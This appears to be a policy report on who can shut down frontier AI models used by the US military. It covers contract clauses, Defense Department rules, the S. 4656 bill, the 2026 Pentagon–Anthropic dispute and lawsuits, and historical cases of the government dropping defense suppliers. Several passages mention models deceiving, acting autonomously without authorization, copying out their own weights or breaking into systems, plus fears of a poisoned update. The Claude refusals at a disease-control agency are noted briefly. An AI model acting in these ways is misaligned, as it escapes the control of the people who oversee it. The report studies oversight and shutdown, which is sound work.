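During its failed talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon proposed to promise that it would "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", with the qualification "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers considered those two words a loophole, thezvi reports. On a plain reading, the Pentagon could have decided that an off switch was inappropriate for some system, perhaps because an enemy might use it, and the promise would not have covered that system. The clause would also have given control of the switch only to the Pentagon.

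### Whether contracts are enough

Tillipman objects more broadly that "regulation by contract" leaves public questions to private deals. A contract binds only those who signed it, and they can amend it in a few days, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did. Many of OpenAI's limits refer to existing law and Pentagon policy. In practice the government decides what those mean, at least at the moment of use, and any legal remedy comes months or years later. If a model reaches the military inside another company's product, the rights may be split among several agreements, and the developer may have little say under any of them.

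She sees more promise in technical control, since a safeguard can prevent a harmful use that a contract can only penalize. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government might tolerate that control to get good models, "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected a rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

The reply is that the contracts are the only binding terms. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* points out that Congress has passed no law on how the military may use AI and that the Pentagon could change its own policies on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can't rewrite a contract alone, and a contract can also prohibit uses that the law allows. Brad Carson, whom thezvi quotes, thought OpenAI's March revision was an improvement because current law lets intelligence agencies analyze commercial data about Americans. But he then played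 an "evil" Pentagon lawyer to show how a narrow definition of "surveillance" could strip the new clause of most of its meaning.

The reply is somewhat persuasive on surveillance, since a flawed limit is better than none. It is much weaker on emergency shutdown, because the published contracts don't require anyone to stop a malfunctioning model, which leaves neither side anything to enforce.

### The Pentagon's own rules for deactivation

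In February 2020, the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. Under the "governable" principle, it committed to building AI systems so that people can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle covers all of the department's AI, including a language model on a classified network.

Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, has more detailed rules for autonomous weapons. Designers must allow commanders "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and trained operators must have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within its time and area limits must stop or request an operator's input. The directive also repeats the governable principle.

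The directive and the one-sentence principle both still apply, and OpenAI's contract cites the directive by its date. But the directive excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover many military uses of frontier models, such as analyzing intelligence, drafting plans and looking for flaws in software. Only the principle covers these uses, and it does not specify who should act, how bad the behavior must be, or how quickly the system has to stop.

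Hegseth's January memo left these rules in place but shifted priorities toward speed. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the effort to make a model act as its makers intend. The 2020 principle would support an officer who wanted to take a useful model offline over a few strange outputs, but doing so would go against the secretary's stated preference.

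Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require the military to prepare for shutting down an AI system before putting it to a "high-consequence" use. Gillibrand introduced the bill on June 2, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. High-consequence uses include support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, and cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would first have to confirm in writing that the preparations were complete, including realistic tests, shutdown procedures, a description of the circumstances that require a shutdown, and a plan for carrying on without the system.

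Each such use would also need an identified person, or chain of people, with the "authority and practical ability" to pause or terminate it. An officer who had the right to stop a model but depended on a contractor to do it would arguably lack the practical ability. The fallback plan may matter just as much, because it is easier to order a shutdown when the unit can work without the system.

The bill would also require frontier suppliers to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering a theft of weights, a model's attempt to copy its own weights out, or tampering with training data. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and any alarming behavior they had not already disclosed, such as deception or unauthorized autonomous action. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees of Congress.

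These duties would apply to any model the supplier develops, including ones it has never sold to the government, so OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been reportable. But an agent can do a lot of damage in seven days, and that reporting period would begin only when the company noticed a problem.

S. 4656 would leave the Pentagon in charge of shutting down military AI systems. The bill gives no outside regulator the power to order a shutdown, and the people who approve a system would work for the same department as those responsible for stopping it.

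### The terms still secret

So the Pentagon and the cloud companies that work for it are most likely the ones who can switch off military copies. This makes a halt technically simpler than one that depends on a distant supplier, as long as the copy stays on the military network. This also means that the Commerce Department could not do to a classified copy what it did to Anthropic's public models in June. Any other agency that wanted a shutdown would have to persuade the Pentagon or ask the president to order it.

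OpenAI's service is the main possible exception, and the "System Oversight" section that the government blacked out may show whether it is one. The answer depends mainly on who has the administrator credentials on the classified side. An order to OpenAI could work if its cleared staff have them. If only the military and its cloud provider do, OpenAI has better filters than Anthropic had but is otherwise in much the same position.

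The public also does not know other important terms of the suppliers' contracts. For any of the suppliers, a contract might let the company suspend service as soon as it finds a dangerous fault, or require it to give notice first. It might require a cloud provider to act on a lab's warning, or to wait for a military order. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon must delete its copies of a model when a contract ends or may keep and modify them. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* calls the department's strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights in AI "conflicted", so the answer may differ between contracts.

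Warren's letter set a July 20 deadline for the full text of all eight agreements. The text would probably resolve most of the uncertainty about who has shutdown authority. Her ten questions cover surveillance, autonomous weapons, targeting and testing, but not who can turn off a model that goes wrong.

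## The Pentagon's attempt to stop using Anthropic's models in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove Anthropic's Claude from its systems while its forces were using the model. The cause was a dispute with Anthropic over who decides what the military may do with Claude, not a malfunction. The episode is the best available test of whether a military can drop a frontier model it relies on. Civilian agencies cut off Claude within days, but the Pentagon still had classified work running on it more than six months later.

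### The dispute over two restrictions

Until then the Pentagon had trusted Anthropic. Its counterintelligence agency cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and the military had used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for military use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of weapons that kill without human control). In an August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Pentagon had considered these terms a security risk.

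In fall 2025, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December to early March, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses, and the court described their correspondence as respectful.

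Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also thought AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law did not foresee, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. This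 account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, and the government did not dispute it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, writing on social media, "We don't need it, we don't want it". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its agreement for classified networks the same day. In an internal memo that The Information, a news site, says it obtained, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

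Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, the first business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

### How long it took to replace Claude

Trump ordered civilian agencies to stop using Claude immediately but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. In the same announcement, he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during that time. When Hegseth announced that the Pentagon was dropping Anthropic, he also declared that the company would keep providing its services until the Pentagon had moved to a new supplier.

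Civilian agencies cut off Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it that day, and the General Services Administration suspended it on a platform that other agencies use. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude and then, on March 2, told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", steps that usually come before such a decision.

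Government lawyers later called these cutoffs "internal IT housekeeping" among optional models. That seems fair for most offices, where staff who lose one chatbot can use another. The cutoff was more disruptive at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal and told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

The Pentagon took much longer. On March 5, its chief information officer gave all parts of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Three months later, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that officials were still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for the classified systems. The 180 days ran out at the start of September. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's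 technology chief confirmed on September 10 that 90 percent of the classified AI workload had been moved off Anthropic's models. Vincent reported the next day that the department was poised to move the rest by October, but it is unclear whether it did.

The Pentagon therefore missed its own deadline, even though officials called the migration fast-tracked and OpenAI had signed on the first day. A new model has to pass the department's tests and then work inside software that contractors built around Claude. Court orders do not explain the delay, because a March injunction that suspended the ban expressly left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers. The 90 percent figure may overstate the progress, since officials probably moved the easiest work first.

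Military users kept working with Claude in the meantime, as the order allowed. The reports of its use for targeting in Iran come from the press, and official statements are vaguer. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that humans make the final decisions, but "advanced AI tools", the military's phrase, could cover many products. A court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) states that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", but it doesn't name the operations.

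According to news reports that the California court cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, in April, as did NASA. If the reports are right, the department was adding Mythos in one agency while removing older Anthropic models elsewhere.

No public figure appears to exist for what the replacement cost the Pentagon. Contractors bore some of the expense. Their trade associations told the court that customers had terminated contracts and that members would have to reengineer products to keep their Pentagon work. Contractors also did not know what to do about products containing work Claude had helped produce. An emergency shutdown would raise the same problem, because switching off a model does not remove the code it has written. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it several billion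 dollars of revenue in 2026.

### The argument over a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". An army has to know that its tools will work when it needs them. The law and elected leaders already limit what it may do, and in the Pentagon's view a private company should not add further limits. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

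His risk memo describes a danger that grew during the talks, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for a role in approving operations, and then turned hostile in the press. Finally, according to the memo, its leadership questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. Government lawyers also pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some users' prompts in 2025.

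Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) put the case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he thinks commanders face too much uncertainty if the supplier of a mission-critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

Anthropic denied wanting a veto. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He presented the two prohibitions as Anthropic's judgment about protecting democratic values and about a product it knew from training and testing. In Anthropic's view, the Pentagon could buy from another company if it disagreed, but could not punish Anthropic for explaining its position in public.

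Anthropic also had answers to the specific complaints. The disease-control agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and the company helped fix the problem. The questioning of a military operation consisted of a remark by one unnamed executive to a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use of its models.

The charge that Anthropic had a veto is weak for the copies the Pentagon already had, because Anthropic had no control over them and relied entirely on the Pentagon's word that it would observe the two prohibitions. The charge is stronger for future models, because a military will want newer versions, and a disapproving supplier could withhold them or train them to behave differently.

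By the summer, government lawyers had shifted to that argument and warned that Anthropic might "poison" an update. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The worry about hidden changes in updates applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic. The government's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

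### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had invoked two supply-chain laws, as Lawfare explained during a July hearing. Anthropic went to the federal trial court in San Francisco to challenge the use of Section 3252, which lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive defense systems. It challenged the use of the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

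Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation on March 26. She said the ban appeared "designed to punish" the company (Tillman, 2026, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*). The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which put the case on hold to wait for the court in Washington.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech, and the Fifth by denying the company notice and a chance to respond. She also found that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary" under Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system.

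Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He gave Congress no discussion of milder measures. The under secretary for intelligence was supposed to provide the risk assessment, but it came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no constitutional or statutory power to issue his order. Lin canceled the designation and permanently barred agencies from carrying out the penalties, but the Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

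The judges in Washington were much more deferential, and on April 8 they refused to suspend the second designation while the case was pending. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the litigation, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

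The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk the 2018 law covers, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over what the law means by a supply-chain risk.

Differences between the two statutes explain only part of the disagreement. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a summary of the San Francisco case, records that the appeals court also rejected the First Amendment and due process claims that Lin had accepted. CCIA, a trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about their position.

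On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Unless that court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the surviving designation supports the Pentagon's restrictions on its own use of Claude. It also supports the restrictions on contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and contractors' dealings with the company that are unrelated to Pentagon work.

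Anthropic has meanwhile worked with other parts of the administration. It briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it to outside users in April. On April 17, Amodei held talks with senior White House officials about working together on the model, which the company called "productive and constructive". The Commerce Department's export order came less than two months later. In September, Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk to the Pentagon and the defense industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

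### If the model had been dangerous

The timetable shows only how long an orderly replacement took. The Pentagon and its cloud provider could presumably have stopped the running copies in a day, but a contract dispute gave them no pressing reason to, so nobody learned how an abrupt loss would have affected operations. The best indications are indirect. Hegseth wanted a "seamless transition" and Trump threatened prosecution to secure one, which suggests that officials expected serious harm from losing Claude overnight.

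The government warned that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a military operation. The Pentagon nevertheless kept using Claude during a war, and Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in court. If officials believed the warning, they decided that sabotage was a smaller risk than doing without the model. People who worry about dependence on AI would predict that decision, and it would suggest that officials might also be reluctant to shut down a model in a real emergency.

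The other possibility is that officials never believed the warning in Michael's memo. Lin concluded this, and the evidence mostly supports her. Michael was still trying to close a deal two days after he wrote the memo, and the government later dropped the main part of his warning. If so, the episode reveals little about how the Pentagon would treat a model it really feared, but it still shows how deeply the department had come to depend on one supplier within about two years.

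Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors. He could sign contracts with them quickly, but Claude was then the only frontier model on the classified networks. The alternatives were still in testing in June. A second supplier helps in an emergency only if its model is already running on the same network and people know how to use it for their work. The Pentagon's later agreements with other companies should make the next replacement faster.

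Having several suppliers also makes it easier to punish a company that raises concerns. Michael held it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. A lab that discovered a dangerous fault in the middle of a campaign would need to raise the same kind of concern. In a court brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI might go catastrophically wrong. A lab would probably still report an obvious disaster, but it might wait longer to report an ambiguous test result, when an early warning would be most useful.

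The case is more encouraging about how fast a government can act when it wants to. Agencies started blocking Claude within hours of a social media post, before the Pentagon completed any formal procedure. Lin's ruling would not prevent such quick action in a real emergency, because she accepted that urgency can justify acting before hearing from the company. The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon even more freedom to exclude a supplier from its own systems.

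But officials used these powers to win an argument over a contract. Congress wrote Section 3252 to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and Hegseth threatened to use it unless Anthropic changed two clauses. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply the model for uses it considered unsafe. A lab that wanted to withdraw a faulty model from the military against the Pentagon's wishes would have good reason to expect the same threat.

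## Defense suppliers the government could not easily drop

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk even though the company was useful to the military. Some older suppliers have been much harder to act against. Over the past 75 years, federal officials have tried to break up, prosecute, suspend or cut off several companies that the armed forces relied on. One lost three-quarters of its assets, and another kept nearly all its contracts after the president threatened to cancel them.

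### AT&T stays whole in 1956

In the 1940s AT&T ran most US telephone service, made its own equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric, and did its research at Bell Laboratories. The Justice Department sued on January 14, 1949, accusing AT&T and Western Electric of monopolizing telephone equipment. It wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which also worked on weapons projects.

AT&T turned to the Defense Department for help with the antitrust case against it, according to Judge Harold Greene's August 1982 opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, which drew on the findings of a congressional investigation. In February 1952 the president of Bell Laboratories asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the case suspended until the Korean War ended, but the attorney general refused. The Eisenhower administration was more receptive. In June 1953 the new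 attorney general, Herbert Brownell, told AT&T's general counsel that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case", according to the counsel's own memo. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson then sent Brownell a letter, drafted by AT&T, saying that splitting off Western Electric would "effectively disintegrate" the organization behind critical defense projects.

The government and AT&T settled in January 1956, and a judge approved the deal after a brief hearing. AT&T kept Western Electric but in return had to license its patents and stay out of any business other than regulated communications. Greene later called these terms "patently inadequate".

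Wilson's letter was one of several reasons. The attorney general was already receptive when defense officials pressed him. The head of the antitrust division had inherited 144 cases and wanted to clear as many as he could, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history of the industry. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, notes that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also did not support the Justice Department's effort to separate Western Electric.

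### AT&T loses its local companies in 1982

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, this time mainly over its control of the local telephone companies. Rivals such as MCI needed the local lines to reach their long-distance customers, and AT&T could overcharge the rivals or refuse to connect them. The trial opened on January 15, 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan became president.

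Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, objected within weeks. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), a study by an Army colonel at the National Defense University, reproduces the correspondence. On February 21 Weinberger wrote to the attorney general that the military's control of its strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network, and that no other network in the country could do the job. He urged the Justice Department not to accept any break-up that would disrupt the network. On April 8 his deputy, Frank Carlucci, asked for the suit to be dismissed.

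That request went to William Baxter, a Stanford law professor who had just taken over the antitrust division. The attorney general and his deputy had both stepped aside from the case because of past ties to AT&T. Baxter told reporters, "I do not intend to fold up my tent and go away", and promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, had warned the White House about Baxter's views before the appointment (Temin, 1987, *Reaching agreement*), but the administration appointed him anyway.

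Pressure on Baxter grew over the summer. Reagan's briefing papers for June 12, now at the Reagan Library, include a report by the general counsels of the Defense, Commerce, Agriculture and Energy departments and the federal emergency agency. They unanimously recommended that the president have the suit dismissed. They argued mainly that Congress would not pass a new telecommunications law while the case was pending, and also that only Congress could properly address defense needs.

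The Defense Department finished its own study on June 30. The study predicted that a break-up would have "a lethal long-term effect" on the nation's ability to rely on the network, and AT&T promptly offered it as evidence at the trial. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981), Judge Greene found that Defense officials had drafted the text but relied on AT&T for almost all the technical content, and that nobody at the agency responsible seemed to have the skills to check it. He admitted the study because the department had held the same opinion since at least 1956, but he gave it less weight than he would have given independent work.

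The White House hesitated. On July 30, presidential counselor Edwin Meese proposed working for the new law first and considering dismissal in the fall, according to meeting notes published by the Reagan Library (2021). The Justice Department asked Greene to delay the trial for 11 months so that Congress could act (The Christian Science Monitor, *White House backs action that could end AT&T suit*, 1981). Greene refused and, according to Time, called the idea "Bizarre". On September 11 he also rejected AT&T's motion to throw out the case. Two weeks later, White House officials made Baxter the administration's only negotiator and told the Commerce Department to stay out of the talks. Bruce Fein, later the FCC's general counsel, recalled in Next TV's *Reagan's Imprint* that Weinberger lobbied furiously and that Reagan stood by Baxter.

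AT&T gave in that December. According to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*, the company feared Congress might pass a law worse for it than Baxter's offer. Under the agreement of January 8, 1982, AT&T gave up 22 local companies with about $115 billion in assets, three-quarters of its total according to American Heritage. It kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and was free to enter the computer business.

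The Defense Department got one concession. The decree, published by the Justice Department, required the local companies to provide "a single point of contact" for national security and emergencies. Defense officials complained that this office had no guaranteed staff, money or authority. Greene agreed that these concerns were legitimate and said he would look at them when AT&T submitted its reorganization plan.

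### Why the same objection failed the second time

Weinberger argued at least as forcefully as Wilson had. But Wilson wrote to an attorney general who wanted to be rid of the case, while the official in charge in 1981 wanted to win it. The two superiors most likely to overrule that official could not take part. Reagan could still have ordered a dismissal, as lawyers from five agencies had asked him to, but he did not.

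Antitrust settlements also faced closer court review by then. In 1956, the judge had said he could "unhesitatingly accept" the attorney general's word that the settlement was in the public interest. The Tunney Act of 1974 required judges to decide that for themselves after hearing from the public. Greene received more than 600 comments and made the parties change several terms. He cited the letter AT&T had written for Wilson as one reason not to leave enforcement to the Justice Department alone.

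The break-up was easier for the military to accept than the one proposed in 1949. AT&T kept the factories and laboratories that Wilson had tried to protect, and telephone lines stayed in service because the same cables and switches kept working under new owners. The companies had until January 1, 1984, to separate, and AT&T had to give the local companies priority support until September 1987. But the military no longer had one company that could plan the whole network and repair it from end to end. Bolling thought this put command of the armed forces at some risk, though he also saw opportunities in a competitive market.

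### Boeing's suspended rocket units

In 1998 Boeing beat Lockheed Martin to most of the work in the Air Force's Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle program, which buys rockets to put military and spy satellites into orbit. According to Air Force Magazine's *Aerospace World* (2005), Boeing had thousands of pages of illegally obtained data about Lockheed's bid. On July 24, 2003, the Air Force announced that Boeing had committed "serious violations of federal law" and barred three of its launch units from new government contracts (U.S. Air Force, *AF announces Boeing inquiry results*, 2003).

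The Air Force also took seven launches from Boeing and gave them to Lockheed Martin, along with three that neither company had yet won, as Via Satellite's *Boeing Acts Fast To Repair Damage* (2003) reported. Defense Industry Daily, citing the Los Angeles Times, values Boeing's lost orders at about $1 billion. Nobody outside the military forced the Air Force to move the launches. It could punish Boeing because it had paid for two families of rockets, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V.

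The Air Force made exceptions to Boeing's suspension when it had no other option. On September 30, 2003, it bought a Delta IV to launch a spy satellite from California in 2005. Marine Corps Forces Pacific's *Air Force Awards Final EELV Buy II* (2003) calls this a "compelling need exception" because only Boeing could carry out the mission. It was the second waiver in two months. The Air Force had agreed to help Lockheed Martin build a $220 million launch pad on the West Coast, but The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003) noted that the pad would not be ready in time.

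Officials expected the suspension to last two or three months, but it lasted 20, the longest for any major defense contractor, according to Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*. The Air Force lifted it on March 4, 2005, after Boeing had made reforms. The settlement was to cost Boeing up to $170 million, and the Air Force could reinstate the suspension if prosecutors indicted the company. Acting Air Force Secretary Peter Teets welcomed Boeing back on the grounds that it was "imperative that we have two proven launch systems", as quoted in FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*. The Air Force could suspend Boeing because it had a second supplier, but a permanent ban would have left it with only one. Even so, the two companies merged their government launch businesses at the end of 2006.

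### The 737 MAX prosecution

Boeing's next serious legal trouble came from its civilian business, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the aviation regulator about the plane's flight-control software. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms of a $2.5 billion settlement.

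In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached a 2021 agreement that let it avoid prosecution for fraud over the 737 MAX. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because of how the government would choose an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department accepted an agreement worth about $1.1 billion, with no conviction and no outside monitor. Relatives of people killed in two 737 MAX crashes objected. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that he disagreed with the department about the public interest but did not have the authority to refuse.

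A conviction could have led agencies to bar Boeing from new contracts, though they could have made exceptions, as the Air Force did in 2003. The case did not interrupt Boeing's defense work. In March 2025, while the charge was pending, the Pentagon chose Boeing to build the F-47, the Air Force's next fighter, under a contract reportedly worth more than $20 billion. It is uncertain whether Boeing's defense work earned it any leniency, because prosecutors justified the final settlement largely by the risk of losing at trial.

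### The review of SpaceX's contracts

During a public quarrel with Elon Musk on June 5, 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, which carries astronauts and cargo to the International Space Station. Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump, Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program* (2025) warned that cancellation would probably derail the space operations of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. SpaceX was due to carry out more than two dozen national security launches over the next few years. The Defense Department had awarded it $7.6 billion since 2003, according to a letter Senator Warren wrote that month.

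The White House followed up the threat by telling the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of about $22 billion in SpaceX contracts so that it would be ready to retaliate, four people familiar with the order told Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online. Officials filled in "scorecards" that gave each contract's value and assessed whether a competitor could do the job better, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration's Attempt to Cut Elon Musk's SpaceX Contracts Thwarted*. A White House official said the review covered other large contractors too.

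They concluded that most of the contracts were vital to the Defense Department and NASA. The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can't Quit Elon Musk's SpaceX* reported that only a few might face further scrutiny. The president wanted leverage over SpaceX and had the authority to end contracts, but had nobody else to give the work to. He could still send future business elsewhere, and Pentagon officials were considering a smaller role for SpaceX in a planned missile defense system. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reported that foreign customers, who also had reason to worry about Musk's unpredictability, were looking for alternatives to the company's satellites.

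Through xAI, SpaceX now also has an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Stopping an xAI model would not legally require anyone to cancel a rocket launch, but an official ordering a halt against the company's wishes would have to consider how Musk might respond. His threat to retire Dragon, which he soon withdrew, gives some indication. An AI lab that sells only models has no comparable way to retaliate.

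### Microsoft after the 2023 break-in

Of these companies, Microsoft most resembles an AI supplier, because it mostly sells the government software. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

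The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, published its findings in April 2024. It blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft, called the company's security culture inadequate, and reported that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The board recommended that Microsoft put security ahead of new features. It had no power to fine the company or suspend its contracts.

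Federal buyers mostly stayed with Microsoft after the Cyber Safety Review Board criticized its security in April 2024. That month the government's cybersecurity agency ordered departments to deal with a Russian theft of emails from Microsoft, and the company gave agencies more of its security logs at no extra charge. In May, Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt objected to a Pentagon plan to buy more of Microsoft's security products. The new administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. That September the General Services Administration signed a government-wide discount agreement with Microsoft that included its AI assistant, Copilot, and forecast savings of $3.1 billion in the first year. An agency could have switched to Google for email, but it would have had to move years of messages and documents, replace its user account system, and retrain its staff.

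### The conditions for acting against a supplier

The most important factor was whether the government had a ready substitute. In every case, it either had one or chose a penalty that left the service in place. The Air Force suspended Boeing from launches that Lockheed Martin could take over, but made an exception for one that Lockheed Martin could not. Trump had every advantage over SpaceX except a substitute, and he kept most of its contracts. The military had no alternative to AT&T's network when the company was broken up, but it did not need one because the network kept running under new owners.

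An independent decision-maker helped in the AT&T case, where Baxter and Greene could consider the Defense Department's objections without having to accept them. But the Air Force punished Boeing without one, and the White House found with SpaceX that independence isn't always enough. Independence matters most when the defense agency exaggerates its dependence on a supplier or relies on the supplier's own account of it. Greene could see that the Pentagon had taken its technical arguments from AT&T. Today, an official who has to judge how badly losing an AI model would hurt might also have to ask the company that sells it.

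These cases differ most from an AI emergency in how much harm delay does. AT&T had kept out competitors for decades, so taking another two years to arrange an orderly separation did little extra harm. The Air Force could also wait while Boeing reformed. A model that is breaking into other systems does more damage every hour, so officials would have a much stronger reason to accept the loss of a service than they had in any of these cases. But they would not have the time that made the AT&T break-up tolerable.

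Switching models ought to be easier than switching rockets, which can require building a new launch pad. Most frontier models take instructions in ordinary language, and developers can often switch a program to a different model with a small change to its code.

Microsoft's customers could in principle have replaced its software, but their accounts, files and habits had grown up around it. The Pentagon's slow move off Claude suggests that AI models become hard to replace in the same way. A government therefore has to have a substitute in place before it needs one, just as the Air Force had to pay for its second rocket before it knew that it would need it.

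Boeing's misconduct did not affect Lockheed Martin's rocket, so moving the launches to Lockheed solved the problem. A replacement AI model, however, might have the same fault as the original. Officials would then have to cut off a service that the military needed and could not replace, which they did not do with AT&T, Boeing, SpaceX or Microsoft.

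## Weapons programs and plants that governments halted

The US government has also halted dangerous weapons work of its own. Between 1986 and 1989 it shut down the main plants that made material for its nuclear weapons, although officials still wanted the material. It had earlier given up biological weapons and suspended nuclear testing for almost three years. In 2023 it grounded a whole fleet of military aircraft. The people with the power to stop the work often depended on it themselves, and the Pentagon is in the same position with the AI models on its networks.

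### Plants that regulated themselves

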